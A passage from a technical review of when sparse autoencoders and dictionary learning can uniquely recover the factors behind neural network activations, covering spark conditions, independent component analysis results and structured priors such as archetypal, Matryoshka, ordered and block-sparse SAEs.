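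The third condition is weaker than the spark condition because it covers only groups that occur. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions. Five atoms are the coordinate directions, and the sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. Those three and the sixth are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4 and the spark condition fails for k = 2. But if the atoms are arranged in a ring and only neighbours occur together, no two groups combined contain all four dependent atoms, and the dictionary is still identifiable. Recovering the codes, however, does require the spark condition.

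Placing the atoms in a ring also reduces the number of groups. If the groups are the runs of k neighbours, there are m of them, each atom belongs to k, and the sufficient sample size is

N = m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m

For m = 10 and k = 2, N is 460, in 10 groups of 46 samples. Each group has 46 because there are 45 pairs of rival atoms, so at least two of the 46 samples must use the same pair. For m = 64 and k = 8, N is about 2 trillion. Arranging the 64 atoms in a square and using its rows and columns as groups lowers this to about 500 billion. For m = 16,384 and k = 64, the ring formula gives more than 10¹⁸⁶.

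No SAE could have that much training data, but the formula gives a sufficient number of samples, and the minimum is still unknown. In simulations with few groups, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the argument almost always succeeds once the number of samples exceeds a small fraction of N. The formula gives such large numbers mostly because it counts every combination that an alternative dictionary might use, including absurd ones.

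### Choosing too many atoms

An SAE's width is a guess, so the case m̂ ≠ m is the normal one. If m̂ is smaller than m, the theorem says that no dictionary of that size can fit the data to within a small enough ε. If m̂ is larger, the number of true atoms guaranteed to appear in the learned dictionary is

m − (r − 1)(m̂ − m)

as long as this is positive. Every surplus atom therefore costs r − 1 guarantees. For m = 64 and k = 8:

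| Atoms in the learned dictionary | Guaranteed true atoms, ring (r = 8) | Guaranteed true atoms, square (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 65 | 57 | 63 |
| 70 | 22 | 58 |
| 73 | 1 | 55 |
| 74 | 0 | 54 |
| 127 | 0 | 1 |
| 128 | 0 | 0 |

With the ring, overestimating the dictionary size by 16% removes the guarantee. For k of 2 or more, r has to be at least 2, so no arrangement keeps any guarantee when the learned dictionary is twice the true size. A wide dictionary may still contain the factors, but sparsity and a good fit no longer prove that it does. With noisy data, oversized dictionaries can also fail to recover the factors.

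### Do neural activations meet the conditions?

The theorem requires exact sparsity, meaning at most k active factors in every sample, while L0 is only an average. A factor that is always slightly active still counts towards k. An analyst can treat weak activity as noise, but this increases ε. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* cites a result that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error must have a spark above 2k. Real SAEs do not reach zero error, so the result does not apply to them.

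*Varied co-occurrence.* Equal group membership is easy to meet, since the data only have to include some suitable collection of groups. The second condition is much harder. If "Labrador" is active only when "dog" is, every group that contains "Labrador" also contains "dog", so the two never separate in the way the proof requires. Nelson and colleagues' own theorem similarly assumes that, for each atom, two random inputs have some chance of sharing that atom and no other. Any strict hierarchy of concepts violates this assumption, and human language contains many such hierarchies.

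*Small, bounded noise.* If the noise has variance s² in each dimension, the noise vector e has length about s√n, or 28s for n = 768. Garfinkle and Hillar's proof allows noise of this length to point in the worst direction in every sample. Random noise rarely does, so they expect that much weaker conditions would be enough for it. Their bounds are therefore probably stricter than random noise requires, but nobody has established by how much.

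Of the conditions for uniqueness, trained SAEs fall furthest short of the requirement that the solution fit every sample. Nelson and colleagues scaled activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, to length 1, and their TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166, so a typical error has a length of about 0.41. If 40 roughly perpendicular atoms contribute equally to a vector of length 1, each has a strength of 0.16, and a reconstruction could omit six of them and still have an error smaller than 0.41.

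SAEs can also fail on synthetic data. In a noiseless dataset with 4,096 true atoms, the true dictionary and codes would have left no error, but an SAE that allowed negative codes left an error of 0.318. When Nelson and colleagues replaced its one-step encoder with a five-step one and added a penalty to keep the atoms well separated, the error fell to 0.001. The penalty alone made no difference, so the one-step encoder was the obstacle.

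### What optimal dictionaries look like on any data

All these theorems assume that sparse factors generated the data. Dorrell (2026) drops that assumption in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* and asks which properties a dictionary must have to be optimal for its training objective, whatever the data are. He studies the L1 objective with unit-length atoms and nonnegative codes, and allows any such code, not only those an SAE's encoder can compute.

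His main result limits how the directions of atoms can relate to their activity. For two atoms with cosine c, where the second is off for some inputs, it requires −c to lie between the smallest and largest values of

z₂/(average of z₂) − 1

over the inputs for which the first atom is off. If the atoms are independent and sparse, this expression ranges from −1 (second atom off) to well above 1 (second atom strongly active), so any cosine is allowed. Independent sparse factors can therefore survive training. So can mutually exclusive categories, at any angles to one another, provided that all of them are off for at least half of the inputs.

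Suppose two atoms form a hierarchy, with "dog" as the first and "Labrador" as the second. Whenever "dog" is off, "Labrador" is off too, so the only value of the expression is −1. Then c has to be 1, which means the two atoms would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains an atom that is active only when another atom is.

The L1 penalty is the reason. Suppose the two atoms are perpendicular and both have strength 1 for a Labrador, so their strengths add up to 2. One atom halfway between them reconstructs the same vector at strength 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with one atom for "dog and Labrador" together and "dog" switched off for Labradors, which interpretability researchers call feature absorption. Minimizing the objective can also replace "dog" with a separate atom for each breed, which is known as feature splitting. In either case, the lack of a latent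 active for all dogs is poor evidence that the network has no general concept of a dog.

Omitting the lower concept from the dictionary does not solve the problem, because a second condition applies to patterns left in the reconstruction error. An optimal dictionary can omit a pattern that varies widely while each atom is off, but "Labrador" doesn't vary at all while "dog" is off. If "Labrador" is omitted, the "dog" atom has to tilt towards the Labrador direction, even if the two directions were perpendicular in the network.

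Dorrell also gives an exact solution for the case of a single direction in the data. With a weak penalty, the optimal dictionary has one atom if the quantity along that direction is at its minimum for more than half of the inputs, and two opposite atoms otherwise. This fits other researchers' observation that SAEs for Gemma 2, a Google language model, contain opposite pairs of latents active on 10% to 50% of inputs.

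If an input activates two SAE atoms with different directions, a new atom pointing straight at that input can reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. With enough atoms, the optimum has one for every ray of data, meaning every set of points in the same direction from the decoder's offset. Inputs very close to the offset need none. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, it used only four, one for each arm. Real activations rarely lie along so few rays, so wider SAEs can keep splitting concepts without reaching a true number of factors.

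Dorrell tested whether an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small meets the main condition. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, he found no violation in about 14 million ordered pairs, nor in sampled sets of up to 100 latents. English Wikipedia produced no pairwise violations either, but French and German Wikipedia, computer code and activations from other layers did. Many of the violating pairs were hierarchical. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. Violations can reveal that a dictionary suits its data badly, because the conditions are necessary for an optimum. They are not sufficient, however, so a dictionary that meets them may still have the wrong atoms.

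## What statistical independence can and cannot settle

Sparsity can identify a dictionary if few factors are active at once and they occur in varied combinations. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the factors are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the values of some reveals nothing about the others. The standard example is a party recorded by several microphones, where each voice is a factor. Everyone may be talking at once, since the codes need not contain any zeros.

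Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consider the blends u = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₁ − z₂ as an alternative decomposition. The blends are uncorrelated, so covariances cannot rule them out. Requiring independence does rule them out, because v must be 0 when u is 2, and must be 2 or −2 when u is 0. If z₁ and z₂ were Gaussian with equal variance, u and v would also be independent, so independence could not distinguish the blends from the original factors, which is the rotation problem of factor analysis.

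The Darmois–Skitovich theorem generalizes this example. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Comon used it in 1994 to prove that, with as many factors as dimensions, an invertible dictionary is identifiable if and only if at most one factor is Gaussian. Any rival independent factors would be weighted sums of the true ones. Unless they are the true factors reordered and rescaled, at least two true factors appear in more than one sum and so must be Gaussian.

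Sparse factors easily meet this condition. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian variable and 297 for a factor that is zero on 99% of inputs and Gaussian on the rest. Sparse coding and ICA also overlap in practice. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* that standard sparse coding with an L1 penalty is equivalent to maximum-likelihood ICA in which each factor has a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked. The L1 penalty therefore already treats the factors as independent.

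### More factors than dimensions

*Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) extended Comon's result to a wider class of dictionaries, including overcomplete ones. If no factor is Gaussian, the dictionary is identifiable if and only if no two atoms lie along the same line. The result does not limit how many factors there are or how many are active at once. The independence argument requires only a spark above 2, whereas the sparsity argument requires one above 2k.

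The triangle of three atoms at 120 degrees, which covariances cannot distinguish from two perpendicular atoms, shows where the extra information comes from. Variance is the second of a series of statistics called cumulants, which add up when independent variables are added. The third cumulant measures asymmetry. If each factor has third cumulant κ, the third cumulant of the data in the direction at angle θ is

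κ·(cos³θ + cos³(θ − 120°) + cos³(θ − 240°)) = 0.75κ·cos 3θ

For positive κ, this peaks at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the directions of the atoms. Gaussian factors have zero κ, so there are no peaks.

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the full distribution of the data. Estimating even the fourth cumulants of a 768-dimensional layer means computing about 14.6 billion distinct numbers. Podosinnikova and colleagues avoid this by computing many covariances, each with the data weighted differently. They prove that, for randomly chosen atoms, their method can recover an atom with high probability if m is below about 2n·log n, or roughly 10,200 for n = 768. They conjecture from experiments that the true limit is about n²/4, or 147,456.

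### One Gaussian factor

Two Gaussian factors always make the dictionary non-unique, because an analyst can blend them as in factor analysis. The case of exactly one Gaussian factor in an overcomplete dictionary remained open until Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, found the exact condition. It concerns the matrices aaᵀ formed from the atoms. Assume that no two atoms are collinear. The dictionary is identifiable, whatever the distributions of the factors, if and only if no weighted sum of

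a₁a₁ᵀ, a₂a₂ᵀ, …, a_m a_mᵀ

equals bbᵀ for some direction b that is not already an atom. The weights may be negative.

These matrices matter because a Gaussian variable has no nonzero cumulants beyond the second. The analyst can recover every other atom from higher cumulants, but the Gaussian factor's atom appears only in the covariance, which is a weighted sum of these matrices. The other factors may contain Gaussian parts of unknown size, so the analyst can move variance between them and the Gaussian factor. If doing so can turn the Gaussian factor's matrix into bbᵀ, then b fits as well as the true atom.

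Wang and Seigal's smallest example uses the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are "French", "poetry" and "French poetry" again, apart from scale. The rival atom is b = (1, 2), for which

bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ

Let s₁ and s₂ be exponentially distributed, let g₁ and g₂ be standard Gaussians, and let all four be independent. The data are

x = (s₁ + g₁ + g₂, s₂ + 2g₂)

and they have two decompositions:

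- atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) with code (s₁, s₂ − g₁ + g₂, g₁ + g₂)
- atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) with code (s₁ + g₁, s₂, g₂)

In both decompositions, the three factors are independent and only the third is Gaussian. The sum g₁ + g₂ and the difference g₂ − g₁ are uncorrelated Gaussians, so they are independent. Both decompositions reproduce every data vector exactly, though their third atoms are 18 degrees apart. They are the two ends of a range, since for any a between 1 and 2, a dictionary with (1, a) as its third atom gives data with the same distribution.

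For a generic (randomly drawn) dictionary, the outcome depends almost entirely on its size. Specifying the direction of b takes n − 1 numbers. For bbᵀ to be a weighted sum of m generic matrices, it has to satisfy n(n + 1)/2 − m equations. Extra solutions become likely once there are no more equations than numbers to choose, which happens just after

m = n(n − 1)/2

Wang and Seigal prove that generic dictionaries up to this size are identifiable and that those with at least two more atoms are not. With one more atom, identifiability depends on n. For n = 768, the largest identifiable size is 294,528 atoms, or more than 380 per dimension. The SAE with 24,576 latents has 32 per dimension.

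Trained dictionaries may still fail the criterion, because they need not be generic. Wang and Seigal (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, show that three atoms in one plane make a dictionary non-identifiable, even if it is far below the threshold. If a network represents "French poetry" in the plane of "French" and "poetry", its dictionary fails the criterion. No known method efficiently checks the criterion for a given dictionary, and the numerical method Wang and Seigal consider takes at least on the order of 2ⁿ steps.

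In the preprint's simulations with six to nine dimensions, the error in the recovered dictionary was low up to the threshold and rose beyond it. Wang and Seigal also applied their algorithm to 7 × 7 pixel patches of photographs, fitting 114 atoms in 49 dimensions. They split the patches into two halves of 400,000 and analysed each separately. The atoms looked alike in both halves, and the two Gaussian atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.99. This is good evidence that the result is stable, but the atoms would also match if the independence assumption were wrong in the same way for both halves.

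### Atoms without codes

Even if independence determines every atom, it does not determine the codes when m exceeds n. In a later paper, *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, Eriksson and Koivunen distinguish three goals: recovering the dictionary, recovering the distribution of each factor as well, and recovering the factors' values with a linear map. They show that the third is possible only if there are at least as many dimensions as factors.

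For example, the point (2, 1) had the codes (2 − t, 1 − t, √2·t), where t can be anything from 0 to 1 if the entries are nonnegative. Suppose the three factors are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. None is Gaussian and no two atoms are collinear, so unlimited data would determine all three atoms exactly. But even with the atoms known, the probability density of the code at t = 1 is only 1.8 times that at t = 0, and every code in between remains possible.

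Sparsity reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. If each factor is active on only a small share p of inputs, with exponential strengths as before, nearly all the probability falls on the two codes with two active atoms. "French" plus "French poetry" then has a probability of about 72%, and "French" plus "poetry" about 28%. An analyst who knew the dictionary and the factors' distributions perfectly would still be wrong about this input more than a quarter of the time. Identifying the dictionary therefore gives stronger support to claims about which concepts a layer can represent than to claims about which concepts were active on a particular input.

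The distributions of the factors can be ambiguous too. Eriksson and Koivunen give an example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no Gaussian factors, so the dictionary is identifiable. Two of the factors contain an added Gaussian part, but the same data could arise if the other two contained it instead. An analyst who knew all four directions therefore still couldn't tell which two factors contain the Gaussian part.

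### Noise as extra Gaussian factors

Gaussian noise in n dimensions is mathematically the same as n additional Gaussian factors, one for each dimension. At first this looks fatal, since two Gaussian factors already destroy uniqueness. But the damage is confined to the Gaussian part. A theorem that Wang and Seigal use in their proof states that any sum of independent factors with no collinear atoms splits into

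x = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂

where z₁ contains the non-Gaussian factors, z₂ contains the Gaussian ones, and A₁ is unique up to order and scale. The atoms of non-Gaussian factors therefore survive Gaussian noise of any strength, given enough data.

The directions in A₂ are arbitrary. If the noise has variance s² in every dimension, any n perpendicular directions describe it equally well, and so do larger sets such as the triangle. An algorithm that assigns atoms to this part of the data can return a different set each time and fit the data equally well, and none of those atoms corresponds to a separate cause that we could identify from the data.

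Factors also cannot always be separated from noise. According to *Identifiability issues in noisy ICA* (Davies, 2004), the dictionary is identifiable despite noise, but the noise covariance is only partly identifiable. If the strength of "French" includes a Gaussian fluctuation, an analyst can instead treat that fluctuation as noise in the "French" direction. Assuming equal noise in every dimension limits this choice, but the data have to justify that assumption.

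### Correlated concepts

The obvious objection is that real concepts are not independent. Photographs of jack-o'-lanterns, for instance, mostly have dark backgrounds. Suppose "jack-o'-lantern" has strength u₁ and "darkness" has strength u₂ + 0.5u₁, where u₁ and u₂ are independent and non-Gaussian. Then

x = u₁a₁ + (u₂ + 0.5u₁)a₂ = u₁(a₁ + 0.5a₂) + u₂a₂

ICA returns the atoms a₁ + 0.5a₂ and a₂, so its "jack-o'-lantern" atom contains some darkness. ICA correctly finds the independent causes u₁ and u₂, but the user wanted the correlated concepts.

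*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) determines how far the independence assumption can be weakened when m = n. The dictionary is still identifiable if knowing one factor never changes the *expected value* of another and the cumulants meet some conditions. This allows factors whose sizes rise and fall together, as long as their signs remain unpredictable. If the expected value of even one factor is allowed to depend on one other, the dictionary generally can't be identified from the cumulants. The weaker assumption still requires uncorrelated factors, so it does not cover the jack-o'-lanterns.

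In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) overcome this limit by examining how each concept affects the input (in their case, an image), which the activations alone do not show. Their first criterion, disjoint mechanisms, requires small changes in different concepts to alter different pixels. Their second, independent mechanisms, allows the pixel changes to overlap but requires them to be perpendicular as vectors of pixel values. The analyst computes how each activation responds to each pixel, then looks for combinations of the activations whose pixel patterns meet one of these criteria.

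Either criterion can provably identify the concepts, however correlated they are and even if they are Gaussian. Both proofs assume that the network represents the concepts linearly and ignores any change in the image that no concept can explain. The second criterion also requires the relative strengths of the concepts' effects to differ between at least two images. Otherwise, "upper sky" and "lower sky" could satisfy it as well as "left sky" and "right sky".

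The theory held on two artificial data sets, each built to meet the conditions of one criterion. On each, the matching criterion recovered the concepts perfectly and the other failed. Leemann and colleagues then trained four kinds of autoencoder on rendered scenes with six factors, two of them correlated. The first criterion gave the best match to the true factors in 11 of 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair. In the most favourable case, it scored 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.574 for ICA and 0.497 for the autoencoder's own axes.

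For an image classifier, ICA scored much higher than the first criterion when the factors were uncorrelated (0.652 against 0.369). When the factors were correlated, the first criterion scored higher, but both scores were low (0.392 against 0.311 at one setting). On a bird classifier, the first criterion found a direction running from black birds to white ones, but this result could not be scored because the true factors were not known.

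This is early work, and Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images meet their conditions only approximately. Their theorems also assume as many concepts as dimensions, so they do not cover overcomplete dictionaries. Text would probably be harder than images because its concepts are unlikely to have disjoint effects. For example, being French and being a poem both affect nearly every word of a passage.

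## How structured assumptions choose among solutions

Sparsity and independence restrict how the factors behave. Researchers can also make assumptions about where the atoms lie, which atoms belong together and how many atoms the data need. Such an assumption usually enters the training objective as an extra term:

average of ‖x − Az‖² + λ·R(A, z)

R is small for decompositions that fit the assumption and large for others. A hard constraint makes R infinite outside the permitted set. If two decompositions reconstruct the data equally well, training favours the one with the smaller R. In Bayesian terms, R is the negative logarithm of a prior probability. Data normally outweigh a prior as they accumulate, but if two decompositions fit every possible data vector equally well, the choice between them depends only on the prior, however large the sample is.

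### The assumptions already in an SAE

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues, by examining which inputs activate a latent, that even an SAE without any extra term makes structural assumptions. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when one weighted sum of the input's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so a flat boundary separates its active inputs from the rest. It can be specific to a concept only if a flat boundary can separate that concept from all the others. A TopK latent has to outscore other latents to be active, which allows its set of active inputs to have more flexible shapes. But TopK assumes that concepts differ in direction and, because k is the same for every input, that they all need the same number of latents.

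To test this, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in two dimensions, each cluster standing for a concept. A flat boundary could cut off the clusters far from the origin but not the ones closer in. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on all of a concept's points and on no others. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one, at any sparsity. TopK did rather poorly on both. SpaDE, an SAE they designed around the distance from each input to a set of learned points, reached 1 on both. The data suited SpaDE because distance separated the clusters.

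In another of their experiments, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The concepts in these experiments were mutually exclusive, whereas the model x = Az + e allows several factors to be active at once. The results therefore show that the choice of SAE matters, but not which SAE is best for factors in superposition.

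### Atoms built from data

An ordinary SAE can point its atoms anywhere, including in directions unlike any activation. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each atom to be a weighted average of data points, an idea from Cutler and Breiman's archetypal analysis of 1994:

aⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢcᵢ, with wⱼᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wⱼᵢ = 1

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the points. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so the cᵢ are 32,000 cluster centres, and training adjusts only the weights. Cluster centres miss the extreme points of the data, so a relaxed version adds a short free vector to each atom.

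In the data set with a single direction v, two SAEs reconstructed everything with pairs of atoms tilted away from v. The constraint would rule out these solutions, because any average of points on a line lies on the same line. An archetypal SAE would therefore have to use v itself.

On real activations the constraint rules out much less. Fel and colleagues standardized their data, which puts the average activation at zero, inside the hull. A short enough atom can then point in any direction in which the data vary, with a larger coefficient making up for its length. Their stability theorem adds no further restriction for two runs on identical data, because any two dictionaries inside the hull already satisfy its bound on the distance between them.

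Even so, runs of the relaxed SAE agreed far more than runs of a TopK SAE. On DINOv2, an image network, the average cosine between paired atoms from different runs was 0.93 for the relaxed SAE and 0.54 for the TopK SAE, while the two explained about the same amount of variance (89.3% and 89.5%). Some of this agreement may come from initialization. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at its own cluster centre, so runs that share their centres also start from the same dictionary.

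The constraint works well for factors that sometimes appear almost alone. The relaxed SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the nearest real activation, compared with 0.45 for TopK. If every activation combined four equally strong factors with perpendicular atoms, the true atoms would have a similarity of 0.5 with the data. Atoms with a similarity of 0.94 would then be blends of factors that often occur together.

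To test recovery, Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects each, trained SAEs with one latent per type of object, and measured how accurately the best latent indicated whether an object was present. On DINOv2 activations, the archetypal SAE scored 0.95 and TopK 0.81. A latent that was never active would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the number of object types, so TopK had learned little. The archetypal result is more impressive because no collage contained an object alone. In a separate test on an image classifier, the relaxed SAE's atoms matched the directions the classifier uses for its classes better than TopK's did (0.50 against 0.29 with 32,000 atoms).

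### Nested and ordered dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, assume that concepts range from general to specific. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE to reconstruct each input several times, first from a small group of latents, then from larger groups that contain it. The loss adds up the errors:

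‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂‖²

where each reconstruction uses a larger group and the last uses every latent.

This works against feature absorption, in which the "dog" latent switches off for Labradors. Suppose the same two perpendicular atoms as before each have strength 1 in a Labrador, and the smallest group contains only the "dog" latent. The smallest group's squared error is then 2 if that latent is off and 1 if it is on. The full dictionary reconstructs the Labrador perfectly either way, so the smallest group's error determines which solution has the lower reconstruction loss.

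The small group also distorts the atom it preserves. If half of the dogs in the data are Labradors, the single direction that best reconstructs all dogs is tilted 32 degrees from "dog" towards "Labrador". If one in ten is a Labrador, the tilt is 6 degrees. The larger groups reduce the tilt but don't remove it.

On synthetic data with 20 factors arranged in a tree, the parent latents of an ordinary SAE switched off when their children were active. The Matryoshka SAE's parents stayed active, and its atoms matched the true ones with only small overlaps. But its training was tuned to the true average number of active factors, which nobody knows for a real network.

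Bussmann and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, and measured absorption using latents for a word's first letter. At an L0 of 40, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It explained slightly less variance, 70% compared with 72%. Choosing between the two by reconstruction alone would therefore have favored the BatchTopK SAE, despite its higher absorption rate.

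However, nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents in every run, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. One reason is that latents within a group remain interchangeable. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) removes this freedom by treating every latent as the end of its own group. Its ordered SAE minimises the average error over all prefixes of the dictionary (the first latent, the first two, and so on), so the most useful latents have to come first.

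Wang and colleagues state a theorem for noiseless data with true atoms ranked by how often they are active. They conclude that if the spark exceeds 2k, the ordered loss is lowest only at the true dictionary, with its atoms in the right order. In this argument, the spark condition makes the solution unique except for the order of the atoms, a harmless ambiguity that the ordered loss removes.

A small example shows that the theorem is also too strong. Three atoms in two dimensions point at 0, 10 and 90 degrees. Each input contains one atom at strength 1, all three atoms are equally common, and the three prefixes are weighted equally. The true dictionary has an average loss of 0.33, because a short prefix cannot reconstruct inputs whose atoms come later. A rival dictionary with one atom at 5 degrees for the first two factors, one at 90 degrees and one unused has an average loss of 0.12. Minimizing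 the ordered objective therefore favors merging the two similar factors.

In simulations with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions and five active at a time, ordering nevertheless helped. The average cosine with the true atoms was 0.81 for the ordered SAE, 0.48 for an ordinary one and about 0.5 for two kinds of Matryoshka SAE. Agreement between runs was 0.66 for the ordered SAE and 0.57 for the ordinary one. The ordered SAE also had the lowest reconstruction error, although the true dictionary would have had none. So training the ordinary SAE had missed a solution that scored better on its own objective, and ordering seems to have helped mainly by improving the training. Part of the gain came from a schedule that froze latents one by one as they settled.

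On Gemma 2, ordered SAEs agreed better than Matryoshka SAEs on their early latents but worse across the whole dictionary of 4,096. Wang and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong order can suppress equally valid alternatives. Frequency is an unreliable basis for an order, since a factor for French may be common in one collection of text and rare in another.

### Blocks of atoms

A single atom cannot represent a concept that varies in more than one dimension, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. An SAE needs several atoms to cover the circle, and they can be placed in many ways. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the atoms into blocks of b and counts active blocks instead of active atoms. Its block-sparse featurizer keeps the k blocks whose codes have the greatest length, and the coefficients inside an active block can take any value, including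 negative ones.

They derive this rule from a spike-and-slab prior. Each block is off with probability 1 − π (the spike). Otherwise, its code is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V (the slab). Switching a block on therefore replaces a probability of 1 − π with a density of π/V, and the most probable code minimises

½‖x − Az‖² + λ·(number of active blocks), with λ = s²·log((1 − π)V/π)

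The prior determines which atoms belong to the same concept, but the rotation problem of factor analysis remains within each block, because a rotation does not change the length of the block's code. Only the subspace that the block spans can be identified, so labelling its individual atoms would be a mistake.

In a synthetic test with a mixture of lines and curved shapes, the blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each factor's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. On DINOv3, a newer image network, blocks of 2 to 4 atoms gave the shortest description length, counting both the code and the remaining error. Much of the saving comes from using fewer bits to identify which parts are active. Specifying 4 active blocks out of 128 takes about 23 bits, while specifying 12 active atoms out of 384 takes about 74. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average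 block effectively used about three. Their measure gives little weight to weak directions, so the true number may be higher.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested how consistent the blocks are. They generated data from 128 factors in 128 dimensions, with four factors active in each sample. Half the factors were straight lines and half were curved shapes such as helices and spirals. They then trained ten featurizers, each with 256 blocks of three atoms, that differed only in their seeds. The blocks explained 77% of the variance in the factors' contributions on average, compared with 36% for an SAE of the same size. Each line, sphere, helix and torus nearly always ended up in a single block. Other shapes were in one block for some seeds and split between two for others.

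Every factor had a block to itself in at least one of the ten runs, which suggests that the splits came from training rather than the data. The splits persisted even with exactly 128 blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs and found that both blocks started learning the same factor early, then moved apart until they covered nearly perpendicular parts of it. A new selection rule that stops strongly overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

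The wrong block size causes a different error. Since every block had three dimensions, some blocks absorbed up to three unrelated lines, which can't be separated because the axes within a block can be rotated freely. Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions didn't solve this, although the correct assignment would have had a lower loss. None of four selection rules found that assignment, because factors settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training.

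### A price for using an atom

An L1 penalty charges for an atom each time an input uses it. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, add a charge for using it at all:

Σ‖x − Az‖² + λ₁·Σ|zⱼ| + λ₂·Σⱼ(largest zⱼ on any input)

The first two sums cover the whole data set, while the last term penalizes each atom once, based on its strongest use. Zhao and colleagues derive this term from a model in which a hidden binary variable indicates whether each atom is used in the data. The assumption that a few atoms account for all the data discourages duplicate and spare atoms.

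In the earlier example with "French", "poetry" and "French poetry", let λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 2, and suppose the data contain French prose at (1, 0), English poems at (0, 1) and N French poems at (1, 1). The "French poetry" atom lowers the total strength for each French poem from 2 to 1.41, but it adds 1.41 to the last term. If reconstruction stays exact, adding the atom lowers the overall objective once there are 25 French poems. The penalty in the last term therefore removes combinations that are rare in the data but not common ones, unless λ₂ grows with the size of the data set.

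The penalty also disadvantages rare factors for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues prove that it eliminates weak or occasional atoms, which they regard as probable noise, but a real factor can also be rare. If a factor has strength t in N inputs and no other atom can represent it, its atom survives only if t exceeds (λ₁ + λ₂/N)/2. With the same λ values, the threshold is 0.10 for a factor in 1,000 inputs and 1.1 for a factor in one.

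On small patches of photographs, the method used 19 of its 128 atoms and had a slightly lower error than a JumpReLU SAE that used 61. This is good evidence of compression, but it does not show whether the 19 atoms correspond to factors, because the comparison did not measure agreement between runs or recovery of known atoms.

### The variational SAE

Any prior distribution on the code implies a penalty, and some penalties do not help. A variational SAE assumes that each entry of the code is Gaussian. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance for each latent, draws a random value from that distribution and keeps the k largest values. The loss penalizes departures from a standard Gaussian. The noise was meant to limit how much information each latent could carry, so that near-duplicates would merge into more general latents.

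Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this does not happen, using a small one-layer language model and 13 seeds for each main comparison. Published versions fix the variance at 1 and skip the random draw, which leaves an ordinary TopK SAE with a penalty on squared strengths, ½‖μ‖². That penalty favours duplicates, because splitting a strength equally between two identical latents halves it. As in factor analysis, a Gaussian prior also gives every rotation of the code the same penalty, so any choice among rotations has to come from TopK.

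With the random draw switched on, explained variance fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The noise caused most of this drop, since removing the Gaussian penalty raised explained variance only to 0.35. The gap between the last latent that TopK keeps and the first it drops was typically 0.0001, far smaller than the minimum noise the design allowed, about 0.05. In one trained model, two passes over the same input selected sets of latents with an overlap of 0.11, where identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0.07. Baker and Li suggest a spike-and-slab prior instead. They tested only one layer, one dictionary size and one sparsity level, so larger models could behave differently.

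### Agreement that a constraint produces

A prior can also make every run agree on a wrong answer. If a researcher fixed all the atoms at arbitrary directions, runs with different seeds would agree perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the data from their agreement. Milder constraints can also produce some agreement that doesn't come from the data.

In Fel and colleagues' archetypal experiments, for example, Convex NMF, an older method that also builds its atoms from data, had the highest agreement between runs on DINOv2, at 0.93. But it explained only 55% of the variance, and in the collage test it had the lowest accuracy of twelve methods, at 0.76. Agreement can also exceed accuracy without a structural constraint. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true atoms, so the runs shared some of their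 errors.

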